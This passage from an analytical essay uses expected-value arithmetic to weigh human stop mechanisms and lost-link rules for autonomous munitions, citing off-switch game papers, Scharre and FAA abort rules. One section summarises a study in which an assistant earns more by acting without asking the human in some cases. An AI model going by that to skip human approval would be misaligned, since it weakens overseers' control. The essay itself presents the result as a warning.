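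Decoys can do the same. Suppose half of the munition's good hits are actually on inflatable tanks, and each wasted munition loses 2 points. The average is then 0.45 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 − 0.1 × 40, or −0.4. Civilians near the target make a mistake more harmful. If a wrong hit loses 100 points, the original munition averages −1.

The sign can also change from negative to positive, because an enemy is likely to put its best jammers around whatever it most wants to protect. If the target is worth 30 points, even a munition that goes wrong in 25 per cent of attacks averages 12.5 points per attack. Commanders therefore have a good reason to set the lost-link rule for each mission instead of for the whole war.

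Bondar estimates that in Ukraine piloted drones succeed about 15 per cent of the time, and drones that steer themselves at the end of the flight about 75 per cent. The difference suggests how much an army can gain from letting a drone carry on. If a hit gains 10 points and a mistake loses 40, the self-steering drone does better if it hits the wrong thing in fewer than 15 per cent of flights, even if the piloted drone never does. Bondar's estimates don't include how often self-steering drones hit the wrong thing.

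Scharre divides lost-link rules into three kinds. A "fail-safe" vehicle may attack only targets that people authorised earlier, and may not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. The fail-dangerous rule makes sense if the average is negative for new attacks but positive for self-defence, which could easily be true of an expensive uncrewed ship. Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes be less risky for friendly forces overall.

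Scharre is more sceptical of cutting the link to keep hackers out, which he calls "a strange choice". Malware can still get in during maintenance, and nobody could then regain control of the weapon. The formula favours keeping the link if the weapon often fails. If it fails in 1 per cent of attacks, the formula favours keeping the link only when the enemy can halt fewer than 4 per cent of attacks. But Scharre is worried about a hacker who turns the weapon on its owners, and a few such attacks could do far more harm than the false halts.

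### Commanders who make mistakes

Real commanders stop some good attacks and fail to stop some bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models such errors by giving the human one probability of being right when the action is good and another when it is bad.

Suppose a commander wrongly stops 10 per cent of good attacks and correctly stops 70 per cent of bad ones. The munition that goes wrong in 10 per cent of attacks then averages 0.9 × 9 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.9 points. This is still more than the 5 points it averages without a stop, but the highest tolerable rate of false halts falls from 44 to 28 per cent.

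For the munition that goes wrong in 1 per cent of attacks, the same commander does more harm than good even without an enemy. The average falls from 9.5 to 8.8 because stopping good attacks loses more than preventing mistakes gains. A commander who catches 70 per cent of this weapon's mistakes would be useful only if they stopped fewer than about 3 per cent of its good attacks.

Operators may also fail to answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes engagements in which an operator's silence either blocks the attack (in the loop) or lets it proceed (on the loop). If an otherwise perfect operator is too busy to answer 30 per cent of the time, the first munition averages 6.3 points in the loop and 7.8 on the loop. An overloaded operator therefore has the same effect on the average as a jammer, and the choice between approval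 and veto follows the same rule as the choice between fail-stop and fail-continue.

The ResQu model also assigns separate values to hitting a target, attacking something else by mistake, failing to attack a real target and correctly holding fire. This is clearer than giving every halt a value of 0, because whoever supplies the numbers has to state how bad a missed target is.

### Commanders who see too little

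A commander who makes no errors of judgment may still lack information that the weapon has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases it can be best for the machine to make some decisions without asking.

In their example, an assistant has code meant to delete files from a human's computer. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old or the new operating system, and the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

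| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code only on the new system, and the average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The human can now tell from the question that the code is new.

A munition might similarly recognise a rocket launcher better than its commander can on a blurred screen, while only the commander knows where friendly troops are. The best arrangement could be for the munition to attack launchers without asking but ask before attacking trucks. It wouldn't necessarily ask more often if the commander had better information. In a variant of the example, giving the human more information raises the average from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks less often.

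These results assume that the human and the machine have the same objective, that asking the human carries no penalty, and that both follow the best plan. Garber and colleagues present them as a warning about the trade-off between getting better results and having a machine that defers to people, not as advice to bypass people. In a war, an enemy who learned which vehicles a munition attacks without asking would know which ones to imitate.

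### An enemy who chooses the moment

The formula treats false halts as random, but an enemy who can cause only a few will save them for the most important attacks. Suppose the value of the first munition's good attacks varies instead of always being 10 points. In 10 per cent of attacks it hits a headquarters worth 50 points, in 80 per cent a truck worth 5, and in 10 per cent the wrong target, which still loses 40. The averages are again 5 points without a stop and 9 with a perfect one.

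An enemy who halts attacks at random has to halt 44 per cent of them before the stop does more harm than good, but one who halts only attacks on headquarters has to halt only 8 per cent of all attacks. This is because each of those halts loses 50 points, while the stop was adding only 4 points per attack. Tests that measure the average rate of false halts would not reveal this danger.

The lost-link rule also affects how much effort the enemy puts into jamming. With the original numbers, jamming makes the owner lose 9 points per attack if the munition is fail-stop and 4 if it is fail-continue. An enemy has less reason to jam a fail-continue munition, so its link may work more often and people may be able to stop more of its mistakes. Swope uses the incentive to jam to argue for autonomy, but it also gives some support to keeping a stop on autonomous weapons.

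### One fault in many weapons

Identical weapons can all fail at once. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had found the fault in testing. He writes that people make many mistakes, but that a whole army very rarely makes the same one.

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. On average, one fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that six or more fail is about one in 2,000. If a single hidden fault causes every failure, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail.

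If the losses add up, a shared fault doesn't change the average loss, and the limit stays at 4 per cent. But 100 wrong strikes in an hour could destroy an army's own front line or bring another country into the war. If that does ten times as much harm as 100 separate mistakes, the expected loss rises from 40 points to 400, against an expected gain of 990, and the limit rises to 40 per cent. A stop can therefore be well worth having on a very reliable weapon if the army uses many at once. It doesn't have to prevent every wrong strike, since a crew that notices the fault after five can still prevent the other 95.

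The stop can also have a fault shared by every munition, as Strategic Air Command feared about its missiles. Losing all 100 munitions during a decisive battle might do the army far more harm than losing 100 attacks spread over a year. The army could reduce this risk by using two or three different receiver designs, but that would require more testing and more spare parts.

### Losses that resist pricing

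Some mistakes have no obvious point value. Scharre gives the example of an armed autonomous drone that patrols during a crisis and attacks a target before its government has decided to fight. The attack could start a war even if the drone correctly identified a target that would be legitimate in wartime.

The probability of an accidental war is as hard to estimate as the loss it would cause. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Suppose an accidental war counts as a loss of 100,000 points and experts disagree just as widely about the chance that a munition starts one in any attack. The extra expected loss is then between 1 and 1,000 points per attack. For the munition that otherwise goes wrong in 1 per cent of attacks, the low estimate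 raises the limit from 4 to 14 per cent, while on the high estimate nobody should launch it without a stop.

The law also forbids some attacks regardless of their military value. A commander can't make up for deliberately attacking a hospital by destroying ten tanks, so a points calculation should cover only attacks the law allows.

### How engineers make the same choice

Engineers have published models of when a machine should abandon a mission. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), which names combat drones among its possible uses, weighs the risk that a defective machine fails against the value of finishing the job. The machine can be normal, defective or failed, and its sensors indicate its state only imperfectly. The paper shows that the best policy has a lower and an upper limit, both of which vary with the evidence. The simplest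 rule, aborting when a warning figure crosses a fixed limit, is not generally the best, partly because aborting takes time and the mission is short.

That suggests an army shouldn't use the same threshold throughout a flight either. A drone with a failing motor may be safer finishing an attack 30 seconds away than flying 20 minutes home. But the paper is about a machine wearing out, and an enemy might fake the signs of a defect to make a healthy drone turn back.

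Sahoo's framework comes closer to the military problem but doesn't weigh the two kinds of loss against each other. Before certification, large corrections to an agent must have at least 90 per cent of their intended effect and moderate ones at least 60 per cent. The framework assigns no value to what an agent could have achieved if its score had not restricted it, so it can't show whether a restriction was worthwhile.

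US rules for commercial rockets partly avoid the problem of rare probabilities by limiting the harm expected from a failure if it happens. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets a limit of 0.001 "conditional expected casualties" for any reasonably foreseeable failure during a significant period of flight. Operators can use flight abort to meet the limit, or they can rely on sufficient demonstrated reliability. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021), in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*, note that the rules no longer require a flight safety system for every mission.

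Suppose falling wreckage would endanger anyone within an area of 1,000 square metres. Over a stretch of sea with one person per 10 square kilometres, the expected number of casualties is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre it is 1, a thousand times the limit.

An army could use a similar test to decide where its weapons need a stop, without first agreeing on how often the weapons fail. It would still have to consider false halts, which matter much less to a regulator protecting the public. It would also have to estimate the harm differently, because wreckage hits people only by chance, while a munition that misidentifies a bus as a tank will steer towards the bus.
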